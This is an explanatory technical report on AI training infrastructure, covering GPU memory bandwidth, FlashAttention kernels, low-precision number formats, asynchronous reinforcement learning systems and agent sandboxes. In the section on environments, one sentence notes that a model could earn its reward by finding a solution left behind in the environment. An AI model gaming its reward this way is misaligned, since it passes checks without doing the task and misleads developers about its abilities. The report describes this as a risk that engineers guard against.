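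Most other operations do little arithmetic per byte at any batch size. Multiplying two long lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results takes half an operation per byte, so an H100 can't exceed 1.7 TFLOP/s on it. Chip designers have made this problem worse by adding arithmetic faster than memory bandwidth. A four-core AMD processor that Williams and colleagues examined in 2008 needed 4.4 operations per byte to reach its peak speed. By the figures in Modal's *What is arithmetic bandwidth?*, Nvidia's A100 needs 156. The B200, from the Blackwell generation, needs 281, about as many as the H100 before it.

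### Fusion and FlashAttention

A program might add a constant to an array, apply a simple function and then rescale the result. With a separate kernel for each step, it reads and writes the array three times. A single fused kernel reads the array once, does all three operations and writes the result once. The arithmetic is the same, but memory traffic falls by two-thirds, and so does the running time if memory bandwidth is the limit.

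Attention is harder to fuse. The model scores each token's query, a list of perhaps 128 numbers, against the key of every other token it can draw on. Softmax then turns each token's row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the row's exponentials. The model uses these weights to average the tokens' values.

Standard attention software writes the whole matrix of scores to main memory, reads it back for the softmax, then writes the resulting weights and reads those back too. For 8,192 tokens, the matrix has 67 million entries and takes up 134 megabytes, compared with about 2 megabytes each for the queries, keys and values. A model repeats this for every attention head, and a layer may have dozens of heads. The matrix is also much too large for the fast memory next to the arithmetic units, which on an A100 is only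 192 kilobytes for each of the 108 processing units.

*FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) avoided writing the matrix at all. Using a method called tiling, its kernel loads a small block of queries, keys and values into the fast memory, calculates the scores for that block, adds the weighted values to a running result and discards the scores. This is difficult because the softmax needs the total for the whole row, which the kernel hasn't finished processing. The kernel also has to subtract the row's highest score before taking exponentials, or the numbers could become too large to represent.

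The kernel therefore keeps a running maximum and a running total, and corrects both when a higher score appears. Suppose the first block contains the scores 2 and 1. The maximum is 2 and the total is *e*⁰ + *e*⁻¹ = 1.368. The next block contains 4 and 0, so the maximum rises to 4. The kernel multiplies the old total by *e*²⁻⁴, which gives 0.185, and adds *e*⁰ + *e*⁻⁴ = 1.018. The new total is 1.203, the same as if the kernel had processed all four scores at once. The kernel corrects the running result in the same way, so the final output is exact apart from rounding.

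For the backward pass, the kernel recalculates the scores instead of storing them. In a test with GPT-2 medium on an A100, this raised the number of operations by 13%, but memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. Researchers had already proposed many approximate forms of attention that use fewer operations, but Dao and colleagues point out that many were no faster in practice because their designers ignored memory traffic.

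FlashAttention's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square, so developers could also use longer texts. Dao and colleagues found that training GPT-2 on longer sequences improved its perplexity by 0.7.

### Why each new chip needs new kernels

FlashAttention-3, written for the H100, does not run on the B200. The bottleneck also moved, because Nvidia doubled the rate of matrix multiplication but left the rate of exponentials unchanged. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) counts the clock cycles for a block of 128 queries and 128 keys, each made up of 128 numbers. On an H100, the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles and the exponentials 1,024. On a B200, both would take 1,024, so the exponentials add to the running time unless they overlap almost perfectly with the multiplications.

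FlashAttention-4 alternates between two blocks of queries, multiplying for one while it calculates the softmax for the other. It also computes 10% to 25% of the exponentials on the chip's ordinary multiply-and-add units, using a polynomial whose error is smaller than that of rounding to 16 bits. It corrects the running result only when the maximum has risen enough to matter. The kernel reached 1,613 TFLOP/s, or 71% of the B200's peak, and was up to 1.3 times as fast as Nvidia's cuDNN library. Later versions of cuDNN adopted many of the same techniques and now perform about as well.

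Attention kernels on Blackwell chips have little speed left to gain. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that reached 1,787 TFLOP/s, or 79% of the peak. It did this by choosing in advance the number that softmax subtracts, so that the running result never needs correcting. In a profile of the kernel, the matrix units were busy for 2,048 of every 2,125 cycles, so eliminating the idle cycles would raise throughput by only 3.7%.

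That record, however, is for attention in which every token can draw on every other. Language models use causal attention, where each token can draw only on earlier ones. In that case, the combined gain over FlashAttention-4 was 3.1%, and the forward pass was slightly slower. The new kernel is also less precise. In the worst case, the relative error in the gradient of the queries was 1.5%, about six times that of FlashAttention-4. Stashuk and colleagues measured these errors on random inputs and did not train a model, so the effect on model quality is unknown.

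### Amdahl's law

A faster kernel shortens only its own part of the training step. If an operation takes up a fraction *p* of the step and becomes *s* times as fast, then

new time/old time = (1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*

Amdahl's law limits the gain from speeding up one part of a step. If attention takes 20% of a step and becomes three times as fast, the step takes 0.8 + 0.2/3 = 0.87 of its old time, a saving of 13%, and even infinitely fast attention would save only 20%.

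Dao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. On GPT-2, their kernel computed attention up to 7.6 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version. But they trained BERT-large, an older language model, on sequences of 512 tokens only 15% faster than the record at the time. They also reported training GPT-2 three times as fast as common implementations did. A 7.6-fold speedup in attention could explain that alone only if attention had taken up 77% of the original training time. Those implementations were probably also slow in other ways.

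The share of a model's computation spent on attention grows with the length of the text. In Llama 3.1 405B, computing attention scores and weighted averages takes about 4% of the operations in a forward pass at 8,192 tokens and about 40% at 131,072. Improving attention kernels therefore helps most with long documents and with AI agents that accumulate long histories.

Nvidia's engineers got a similarly modest gain from speeding up the router in a mixture-of-experts model. They made its kernels five times as fast, partly by replacing 64-bit arithmetic with 32-bit. Together with related changes, this sped up training by 5%. The router can't have taken more than about 6% of each training step's time to begin with.

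### Compilers and kernel languages

Compilers do the simpler kinds of fusion automatically. Google's XLA does this for JAX and other frameworks, and torch.compile does it for PyTorch. Both record the researcher's program as a graph of operations, find neighboring operations that can share a pass through memory, and generate kernels for the chip. Researchers therefore don't have to write a kernel for every small change to a model. The benefit is smaller in training, because some intermediate results still have to go to memory for the backward pass. A compiler that only merges and reorders operations also would not have produced FlashAttention, which required a different way of calculating the softmax.

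Engineers write kernels themselves for the operations that matter most, and AI systems now write some too. The traditional choice on Nvidia chips is CUDA C++, which gives control over almost every detail but is slow to write. Triton, introduced in 2019, lets programmers describe operations on whole blocks of numbers in Python and leaves most details to a compiler. Zadouri and colleagues found that FlashAttention-4's forward pass ran 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton version on the B200.

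Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in CuTe DSL, a Python-embedded language that offers the same control as Nvidia's C++ tools. Compiling the forward kernel took 2.5 seconds, compared with 55 seconds for FlashAttention-3. Earlier versions typically needed hundreds of precompiled kernels for different kinds of attention, so faster compilation can save hours. The researchers say engineers with a few months of GPU experience can now contribute useful extensions.

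The performance gap between Triton and CuTe DSL comes largely from how much control each gives programmers. Stashuk and colleagues wrote a kernel in TLX, an extension of Triton that lets programmers manage memory and timing directly, and it beat FlashAttention-4 in most tests. They caution that they compared particular programs, not the languages themselves.

DeepSeek wrote kernels for its V4 models in a language called TileLang. The models' unusual design would have produced hundreds of small PyTorch operators, and *DeepSeek-V4* reports that fused TileLang kernels replaced the vast majority of them. The engineers could also use TileLang to quickly try new variants of attention, then tune the same code for production. TileLang's compiler uses a theorem prover, Z3, to check claims about array positions, such as that two writes can't collide. If a claim holds, the compiler can apply optimizations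 that would otherwise be unsafe. The checks add a few seconds to compilation.

These kernels made it practical for DeepSeek to widen the paths that carry information from layer to layer, which improves the model but requires much more memory traffic. Fused kernels, selective recalculation and better scheduling limited the extra time to 6.7% of a pipeline stage. For the next model, DeepSeek redesigned these paths to make fusion easier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that one kernel now replaces four and halves the traffic. In such cases it's hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the model's design and how much from the kernels.

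### Removing the wait for the central processor

Every kernel starts with a command from the server's central processor, which usually queues up work before the chip needs it but falls behind if the kernels are too short. If each kernel runs for 10 microseconds but the processor needs 50 microseconds to prepare it, the chip works only 20% of the time, however well the kernels are written. Faster chips make this worse because they shorten the kernels but not the preparation.

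Fusion reduces the number of commands, and DeepSeek also cut the time spent on each one. Python code used to check that the arrays had the right shape and type before each kernel started, which took tens or hundreds of microseconds. TileLang's compiler now generates a small program that does these checks in less than one microsecond.

CUDA graphs go further by letting the software record the full sequence of kernels once, which the chip can then replay after a single command. This works only if the sequence, the array sizes and the memory addresses stay the same, which is a problem for mixture-of-experts models. The number of tokens each expert will receive isn't known until the router has run, so the processor had to wait for the chip to return those counts before it could start the experts' kernels.

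Nvidia solved this for its 2026 entries in MLPerf Training 6.0, an industry contest for training speed. Its kernels read the array sizes directly from the chip's memory, where the previous kernel stored them, and the chip manages a pool of memory set aside in advance. The processor no longer takes part in the training step, which also removes small differences in speed between processors that can delay an entire cluster of more than 2,000 chips. Together with new fused kernels, the change sped up training by more than 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and by 93% for GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference, but smaller models have shorter kernels and so lose more time waiting. The graphs also take up extra memory, which not every chip has free.

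### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a fraction that sets its precision. The common 16-bit format for training, bfloat16, has 8 bits for the exponent and 7 for the fraction. It covers the same range as a 32-bit number, but rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. The 4-bit format on Nvidia's chips can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

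Circuits that multiply short numbers need less space, and the same wires carry twice as many of them, so halving the bits can double the peak rate:

| Format | H100 peak (TFLOP/s) | B200 peak (TFLOP/s) | Operations per byte needed on a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 989 | 2,250 | 281 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 4,500 | 562 |
| 4-bit | not supported | 9,000 | 1,125 |

The figures come from Modal, and the H100's lack of 4-bit support from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM*. Shorter numbers take fewer bytes to move, which offsets the increase in the last column. A matrix multiplication in 4 bits does four times as many operations per byte as one in 16 bits, so it still needs a batch of about 280 tokens. Moving fewer bytes also speeds up kernels limited by memory.

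Chips reach the higher rate only when both inputs are in the shorter format. DeepSeek stores the expert weights of its V4 models in 4 bits but multiplies them by 8-bit activations, which on existing chips is no faster than multiplying two 8-bit numbers. For now, the 4-bit weights save memory and reduce data traffic but don't speed up the arithmetic. DeepSeek estimates that future hardware could do such mixed multiplications a third more efficiently.

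With so few values available, software has to scale numbers before rounding them. It divides them into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block, chosen so that the largest entry becomes 6. If the largest entry is 0.012, the factor is 0.002, and an entry of 0.003 becomes exactly 1.5. But if the block also contains a 0.6, the factor rises to 0.1, and both smaller numbers round to zero. With smaller blocks, each outlier affects fewer numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16 numbers, half as many as in MXFP4, the industry standard. Because each block also stores an 8-bit factor, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number rather than 4. *MpFA* (2026) uses NVFP4 for an attention kernel because its blocks and factors suit the numbers in attention better than MXFP4's do.

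Two more techniques help keep training stable. Stochastic rounding turns a gradient of 0.1 into 0.5 one time in five and into zero otherwise, so the average is still 0.1. Ordinary rounding would turn it into zero every time, and the weight would never change. A Hadamard transform mixes the numbers within a block before rounding, which spreads an outlier over its neighbors.

How much quality 4-bit training costs depends on the recipe. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and compared its final loss, a measure of prediction error, with that of a 16-bit run:

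| Recipe | Loss above the 16-bit run |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's NVFP4 software, last four blocks of layers in 16 bits | 0.87% |
| Nvidia's NVFP4 software | 1.34% |
| MXFP4, stochastic rounding and Hadamard transform | 2.11% |
| MXFP4, stochastic rounding only | 6.53% |

These gaps in loss correspond to larger differences in compute. If doubling a model's training compute lowers its loss by 3.5%, making up for a gap of 0.87% would take about 18% more compute, which is small compared with the gain from doing arithmetic up to four times as fast. Making up for a gap of 6.53% would take about 3.4 times as much compute, which would cancel nearly all of that gain. The losses come from a single batch at the end of each run, so small differences between recipes may be due to chance.

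Longer runs have given better results. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4*, the loss of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter 4-bit model stayed close to that of the 8-bit version throughout 10 trillion tokens, though this does not show how far either was from 16-bit training. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* compared 4-bit with 16-bit training for models of 8 and 30 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens. Its recipe combined several published techniques, each of which measurably improved the loss, and came closer to the 16-bit result than any earlier 4-bit recipe its authors knew of at that scale. The paper also found that unbiased rounding helps some numbers in the backward pass much more than others.

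Low precision can also make a run fail outright. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traced one such failure to FlashAttention. The backward pass uses a saved copy of the attention output, and rounding that copy makes it slightly inconsistent with the attention weights that the kernel recalculates. Stashuk and colleagues guard against this by recomputing the affected term for the first 128 tokens of a sequence, where the mismatch matters most.

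Many training runs have therefore left attention in 16 bits. But Nvidia moved it to 8 bits in its MLPerf entry for DeepSeek-V3 and found no loss of quality on the benchmark. Going to 4 bits brings back the problem of the exponentials, because on a B200 the multiplications could drop from 1,024 cycles to 256 while the exponentials would still take 1,024. *FLAMIA* (2026), which presents 4-bit and 8-bit attention kernels for training, notes that the newer B300 calculates exponentials twice as fast. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) saves time elsewhere by reusing the forward pass's 4-bit numbers directly in the backward pass, which sped up a complete update of an 8-billion-parameter model.

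### How far these methods can go

Utilization cannot pass 100%, so a developer at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better kernels, scheduling and communication. The practical limit is lower. According to *How To Scale Your Model*, H100s and B200s usually reach only 80% to 85% of their advertised peak, while TPUs get closer to 95%. Power limits are one reason. A developer who went from 40% to 80% would gain a factor of two.

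Number formats have a limit too. Going from 16 bits to 4 raises a B200's peak throughput fourfold, but only two more halvings are possible, and a 1-bit number can take just two values. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is also smaller when some layers stay at higher precision. Nvidia kept 16% of the main matrix layers in its 12-billion-parameter model at higher precision. If those layers do 16% of the arithmetic and run at the 16-bit rate, the whole set takes 0.16 + 0.84/4 = 0.37 of the original time. That makes it 2.7 times as fast as in 16 bits, but only 1.35 times as fast as if all the layers ran in 8 bits.

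## Why does reinforcement learning depend so heavily on infrastructure?

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate its own training data during the run, whereas pre-training uses text that already exists. The model generates this data one token at a time, which leaves most of a chip's arithmetic units idle. The training loop therefore has to include a complete system for serving the model. Training agents also requires a large supply of computers on which the model can run programs.

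### The loop

At each step, the model writes several attempts, or rollouts, at each problem in a batch. A checker scores them, for example by comparing an answer with the known answer or running a program's tests. The trainer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and sends the new weights to the chips that generate the next rollouts.

Many developers use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a method from DeepSeek that compares attempts at the same problem. An attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, often divided by the spread of the rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so before any division each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

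*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generation takes 50% to 80% of each training step. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026) works through a typical batch of 64 problems, with eight attempts at each and 32,000 tokens per attempt. One H100 running a 32-billion-parameter model produces about 1,200 tokens per second across all the attempts it is running at once, so the batch takes about 3.7 hours, or 28 minutes on eight chips. A run may need hundreds of such batches.

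### The arithmetic of decoding

Running a language model has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it produces the output one token at a time and has to read the model's weights from memory for each token. An H100 decoding a single sequence does only one operation for each byte it reads, which limits it to about 0.3% of its peak speed.

The same arithmetic sets a minimum time for long attempts. A 32-billion-parameter model has 64 gigabytes of weights, which an H100 takes 19 milliseconds to read for each token. One attempt can therefore grow by at most 52 tokens per second, and 32,000 tokens take at least ten minutes. Extra copies of the model on other chips can't speed up a single attempt, because each token depends on the one before it. Splitting the weights across chips reduces the time but adds traffic between them.

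Chips work more efficiently when they process many sequences at once, because they read the weights once for all of them. With 64 sequences, an H100 does 64 operations per byte read and can reach 22% of its peak. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) found that the throughput of a 7-billion-parameter model on an H100 rose almost in proportion to the number of sequences up to 128, and kept rising until 256.

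Memory limits how many attempts a chip can generate at once. The attention step needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, so serving software stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the chip would have to process the whole text again for every new token, which for a 32,000-token attempt means processing about 16,000 times as many tokens. But the cache is large. Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token. At 16 bits per number, that comes to 262 kilobytes per token, or 8.4 gigabytes for 32,000 tokens. After loading the weights, an 80-gigabyte chip has room for only one attempt of that length. The chip must also read a separate cache for each attempt, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache-reading time per attempt.

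### Serving more sequences at once

Several methods raise the number of sequences a chip can handle, or the number of tokens it gets from each reading of the weights.

Early serving software reserved enough memory for the longest possible output. If the limit was 32,000 tokens and an attempt ended after 4,000, seven-eighths of the space was wasted. vLLM, an open-source serving engine released in 2023, instead divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows, much as an operating system assigns pages of memory. Continuous batching reduces idle time by starting a new sequence as soon as one ends, without waiting for the rest of the batch.

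Prefix reuse saves prefill work. All attempts at a problem begin with the same prompt, so the engine can process it once and reuse the cached blocks for every attempt. Agents benefit more, because an agent's entire history is sent back as the prompt after each tool call. If each of 50 tool calls adds 1,000 tokens, prefix reuse cuts the number of tokens the engine processes from 1.3 million to 50,000. The open-source engine SGLang stores shared prefixes in a tree to find them quickly.

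Speculative decoding produces several tokens each time the chip reads the large model's weights. A small draft model proposes, for example, four tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It keeps the tokens before the first rejection and adds one of its own. The acceptance rule leaves the large model's output probabilities unchanged. If each proposed token has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. The method helps most when few sequences are running, because a large batch leaves the chip with less spare arithmetic capacity.

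Prefill and decode also interfere with each other. Prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, so one long prompt can delay the next token of every other sequence on the same chip. Large services often run the two phases on separate machines and send the cache from one to the other. Sending the 8.4-gigabyte cache above takes about 0.2 seconds over a 400-gigabit link, while decoding takes minutes.

Lower precision also helps. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that DeepSeek's models generate rollouts directly with 4-bit expert weights. During training, the software rounds the same weights to 4 bits before using them, so the trained model and the generating model behave alike.

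### One slow attempt can hold up a cluster

Continuous batching works well for a public service, where new requests keep arriving. In conventional reinforcement learning, requests stop arriving at the end of each batch, because the updated model has to generate the next batch.

The slides for *AReaL*, a training system from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Ant Group, describe a batch in which most attempts take ten minutes and one takes two hours. Suppose eight chips handle eight attempts each and start no new ones until the whole batch finishes. The 63 short attempts and the long one use 63 × 10 + 120 = 750 minutes of generating capacity out of the 64 × 120 = 7,680 available, so about 90% goes unused. If new attempts could start as places became free, the same chips would finish about 650 attempts of this mix in two hours instead of 64.

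Very long attempts turn up in nearly every batch. Hu and colleagues found that the longest 1% of responses were more than ten times the median length, both on a public mathematics dataset and in production. A batch of 512 contains about five of these on average. Adding chips wastes more computing time, because the long attempt takes as long as before and more chips sit idle until it finishes. Dropping long attempts would save time, but hard problems often need long reasoning, so the model would lose some of its most useful examples and learn to favor short answers.

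### Letting the generators run ahead

The usual remedy is asynchronous training. One group of chips generates attempts continuously, another trains on the finished ones, and a buffer connects them. Hugging Face surveyed 16 open-source libraries in March 2026 and found that this design had become standard.

The simplest version stays one batch ahead, so that the generators write the next batch while the trainer learns from the last. This hides the training time, but the generators still wait for the longest attempt. More recent systems remove that wait, and differ mainly in what happens to unfinished attempts when new weights arrive:

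- AReaL interrupts them, recalculates their caches with the new weights and continues.
- PipelineRL, from the software company ServiceNow, changes the weights between two tokens and keeps the old cache, which interrupts generation only briefly.
- DORA leaves the old weights on some of the chips until the attempts that began with them are finished. Because the weights match, it can move a cache to another machine without recalculating it, which shortened generation from 183 to 166 seconds in one test.

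The new weights also have to arrive quickly. Transferring a 70-billion-parameter model took 112 seconds in OpenRLHF, an earlier open-source system, and 1.15 seconds in Meta's *LlamaRL* (2025). LlamaRL sends each piece of the model directly from one chip's memory to another's, and took 2.3 seconds to transfer a 405-billion-parameter model.

But the attempts now come from slightly older weights than those the trainer is updating. Piché and colleagues express the tradeoff as a product:

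reward gained per second = reward gained per attempt × attempts per second

Asynchronous training raises the second factor and tends to lower the first. If writing an attempt takes 12 minutes and the trainer updates the model every minute, the first tokens are 12 updates old when the attempt is finished. With more training chips, updates come faster, so the first tokens are even more updates old by then.

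### The cost of stale data

The standard update rule assumes that the current model wrote the attempts. With older data, it gives too much weight to tokens the current model would seldom choose, and too little to those it now prefers. Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each token's contribution by a ratio:

weight = current model's probability of the token ÷ probability when the token was written

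If a token's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25, the token counts half as much. If it has risen from 0.01 to 0.2, the token counts 20 times as much, and a few such tokens could dominate an update. Most systems therefore cap the ratio of new to old probability. PipelineRL uses a cap of 5, and *LlamaRL* recommends between 2 and 10. A cap makes training steadier but leaves part of the error uncorrected.

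PPO, a widely used training method, also limits how far an update can move the model from the version that wrote the data. If that version is many updates old, the limit pulls the model back toward a worse one. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AREAL*, solved this by measuring the limit from the model as it was just before the current update, while still using the older model's probabilities in the ratio. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 250 steps and tested it on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

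| Maximum age of data, in updates | Score with ordinary PPO | Score with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 41.8 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Data up to eight updates old did little harm with the correction. Without it, a limit of four updates ruined the run, although a limit of eight scored better, which suggests that chance played a part. Most of the speedup came from the first few updates of delay. Throughput rose from 129,000 tokens per second with no delay to 269,000 with a limit of one update and 372,000 with a limit of eight.

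Another approach is to throw old data away, which wastes the work of generating it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the age an attempt gains while being written from the age it gains waiting in the buffer. Its method rejects more attempts as the buffer fills. On math problems, this gave better results than unfiltered asynchronous training and kept most of the time saved by training asynchronously. Other researchers have changed the training method itself. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) reweights the attempts in GRPO and proves that training still converges when delays are random, while *GAC* (2026) makes its correction in the optimizer.

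Interruptions can also distort the training data. DeepSeek's scheduler may stop a rollout job at any time to free up chips for more urgent work. Suppose half of all attempts at a problem are long, and an interruption stops half of those but none of the short ones. If the software restarts the stopped attempts from scratch, half of them will turn out short, and the share of long attempts will fall from 50% to 37.5%. The model would then learn from a sample biased toward short answers. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a log that records every token as the model produces it, so an attempt can continue where it stopped, even after a hardware failure.

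### How much faster the new systems are

Published speedups range from about 1.1 to more than 20, and much of this range comes from the choice of baseline.

| System | Model and chips | Baseline | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridFlow | 7B, 128 GPUs | Best earlier system | 1.5–1.7× |
| AReaL | 1.5B, 128 H800s | verl, synchronous | 2.3× |
| AReaL | 32B, 384 H800s | verl, synchronous | 1.5× |
| PipelineRL | 7B, 128 H100s | Its own synchronous mode | about 2× |
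| LlamaRL | 8B, 256 H100s | Synchronous, same layout for both phases | 2.5× |
| LlamaRL | 405B, 1,024 H100s | Synchronous, same layout for both phases | 10.7× |
| DORA | 32B, 128 H800s | Synchronous | 2.1× |
| DORA | 32B, 128 H800s | Asynchronous, with interrupted attempts | 1.1× |

HybridFlow, released as the open-source library verl, is synchronous and gains speed by arranging the model differently for training and generation. On eight chips, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model might train best split into eight pieces but generate faster as four copies, each split into two pieces (Sheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *HybridFlow*). HybridFlow switches between such layouts without storing the weights twice. The paper reports a speedup of up to 20.57 times, but that figure comes from a comparison with a system that generated text without a key-value cache.

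LlamaRL's 10.7-fold speedup also came from several changes. The baseline took 636 seconds per step, with the model split into 64 pieces for both training and generation. Running the two phases in parallel on separate chips, with the model split into 32 pieces, cut this to 241 seconds. Splitting it into 16 pieces and generating more sequences at once cut the time to 101 seconds. With 8-bit weights, the generators needed only eight pieces, and a step took 60 seconds. Asynchronous training therefore accounted for at most a factor of 2.6, and the other factor of 4 came from layouts and precision that the baseline couldn't use. A synchronous system with HybridFlow's flexibility would probably have come closer to LlamaRL's speed.

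Fu and colleagues report that their system, AReaL, was up to 2.77 times faster than a synchronous version of itself, taking 14.8 hours instead of 41.0. Verl would have needed an estimated 33.6 hours, about 2.3 times as long as AReaL. Final scores were within about one point of each other. AReaL's advantage over verl shrank as models grew, whereas LlamaRL's advantage over its fixed baseline increased, and the different baselines probably explain much of this difference. Piché and colleagues also estimated part of their baseline's throughput instead of running it on all 128 chips.

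DORA's speedup depends on what is measured. On 64 chips, its "rollout" phase was 8.2 times as fast as in synchronous training, but this phase includes only generation that doesn't overlap with training. The full step was 1.56 times as fast. In production, Meituan used 4,096 accelerators to train a mixture-of-experts model with about 500 billion parameters, and reports an overall speedup of 2 to 4 times over a well-tuned synchronous system. Generation sped up more on agent tasks than on mathematics, as expected if agents' attempts vary more in length. *Pistis Technical Report* (2026) likewise reports a speedup of about two times for an asynchronous version of verl.

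The best-supported estimate is that asynchronous training improves on good synchronous software by a factor of 1.5 to 2.3, and by more when attempts are very long. The gain is much smaller when the comparison is with another asynchronous system.

Generation can require more chips than training. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes twelve reinforcement-learning jobs that produced more than 80 million rollouts, with capacity for up to 1,920 training chips and 8,576 generating chips. The generating chips outnumber the 6,144 that Reflection used to pre-train Beam. The best split between training and generation varies. Fu and colleagues gave three-quarters of their chips to generation, while Piché and colleagues gave it only 48 of 128.

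### Does infrastructure change the final result?

A faster system might only bring the same result sooner, or it might lead to a better model. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on separating these effects. They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems and fitted a curve to its success rate on problems held out from training:

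gain after compute *C* = maximum gain ÷ (1 + (*C*₍mid₎/*C*)ᴮ)

The curve levels off at the model's maximum possible gain. *C*₍mid₎ is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises. The researchers called their best recipe ScaleRL, and used the first half of a 100,000 GPU-hour run to predict its final result.

PipelineRL's asynchronous design reached about the same performance ceiling as a design that generates in large batches, but it used less compute because the chips were idle for less time. Most other design choices also affected speed more than the ceiling.

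Numerical mismatches between generators and trainers lowered the performance ceiling. The two use different kernels, so they can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical, which distorts the importance-sampling ratio. Computing the model's last layer in 32-bit precision on both sides raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, far more than the variation of about 0.02 between repeated runs. The fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of ScaleRL was in place, since that recipe uses a more robust training objective, but it still helped a larger mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek went further and wrote kernels that give bit-for-bit identical results in training and inference.

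Khatri and colleagues also found that longer attempts and larger batches raised the ceiling, although both slowed progress at first. A model allowed about 32,000 tokens per attempt learned more slowly than one limited to 14,000, but eventually overtook it. Long attempts are what synchronous systems handle worst, so better infrastructure can indirectly raise the ceiling by making them practical.

### Environments for agents

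Asynchronous training is older than language models. DeepMind's IMPALA, from 2018, had many processes play games on ordinary processors while a central learner updated the network, and it used capped importance ratios to correct for data from older versions of the network. The networks had only millions of parameters, and simulating the environment was often the slow part. Nvidia's Isaac Gym and Google's Brax, both from 2021, therefore moved physics simulation onto the accelerator, where thousands of simulated robots could run in parallel alongside the network. With language models, running the model instead became the part that took the most computation.

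With agents, the environment has become a bottleneck again, and agent environments are harder to move onto an accelerator. A coding agent needs an operating system, a copy of the software project and the tools to build and test it. Each attempt runs in its own sandbox, which preserves files and processes between commands and keeps the attempt from affecting others. Sandboxes run mainly on ordinary processors, and the chips that generate the model's output may have to wait for them.

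DeepSeek's sandbox system, DSec, runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once in a single cluster. *DeepSeek-V4* describes four types, from simple function calls to full virtual machines with any operating system, all used through the same programming interface. Copying a complete disk image for every sandbox would take too long, so DSec loads blocks of data only when a program needs them. It also logs every command and its result. When the scheduler pauses a training job, the sandboxes stay in place. When the job resumes, the software reads the finished commands' results from the log, because running the commands again could, for example, delete a second file or add the same entry twice.

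Reinforcement learning also requires building environments for the model to train in. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) reports that building them by hand was impractical, so DeepSeek has agents build them on the same infrastructure, and a separate platform checks their quality. The engineers have to prevent information from leaking between building and training, because the model could earn its reward by finding a solution left behind in the environment.

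Amazon's *Sandman* (2026) illustrates the demand for sandboxes outside DeepSeek. Over two weeks, 122 training runs for coding agents created 3.1 million sandboxes, about 25,000 per run, while using at most 432 B200 chips at a time. Requests came in bursts and often used the same images, so the service keeps a pool of sandboxes. According to Hugging Face, the Chinese company MiniMax trained its M2.5 model with more than 100,000 different agent setups and environments and processed millions of attempts a day.

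### Which capability gains needed this infrastructure?

The first openly described reasoning models didn't need the newest systems software. Khatri and colleagues put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. At half the speed, it would have taken only 7.5%. It did need efficient serving with a key-value cache, because generating thousands of tokens per attempt without one would have taken a prohibitive amount of compute, but such caches were already standard.

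Infrastructure matters more as runs grow. Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold rise in reinforcement-learning compute from OpenAI's o1 to its successor o3, and a similar rise from xAI's Grok-3 to Grok-4. At ten times R1-Zero's compute, training at half the speed would take another million GPU-hours. Coding agents also need some form of sandbox to run the tests that determine their reward. The number of sandboxes limits how many attempts a model can learn from.

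The benchmark scores of finished models are weaker evidence of infrastructure's effect than controlled comparisons. Beam solved 81.1% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, after a training campaign with tens of millions of rollouts. But the score also depends on the base model, the training problems and the way Reflection merged several specialized models into one. The same is true of o3 and Meituan's models. In each case, capabilities rose together with infrastructure, so the scores don't show how much the infrastructure contributed. In the controlled comparisons in *AREAL* and *LlamaRL*, the new systems reached similar scores in less time.

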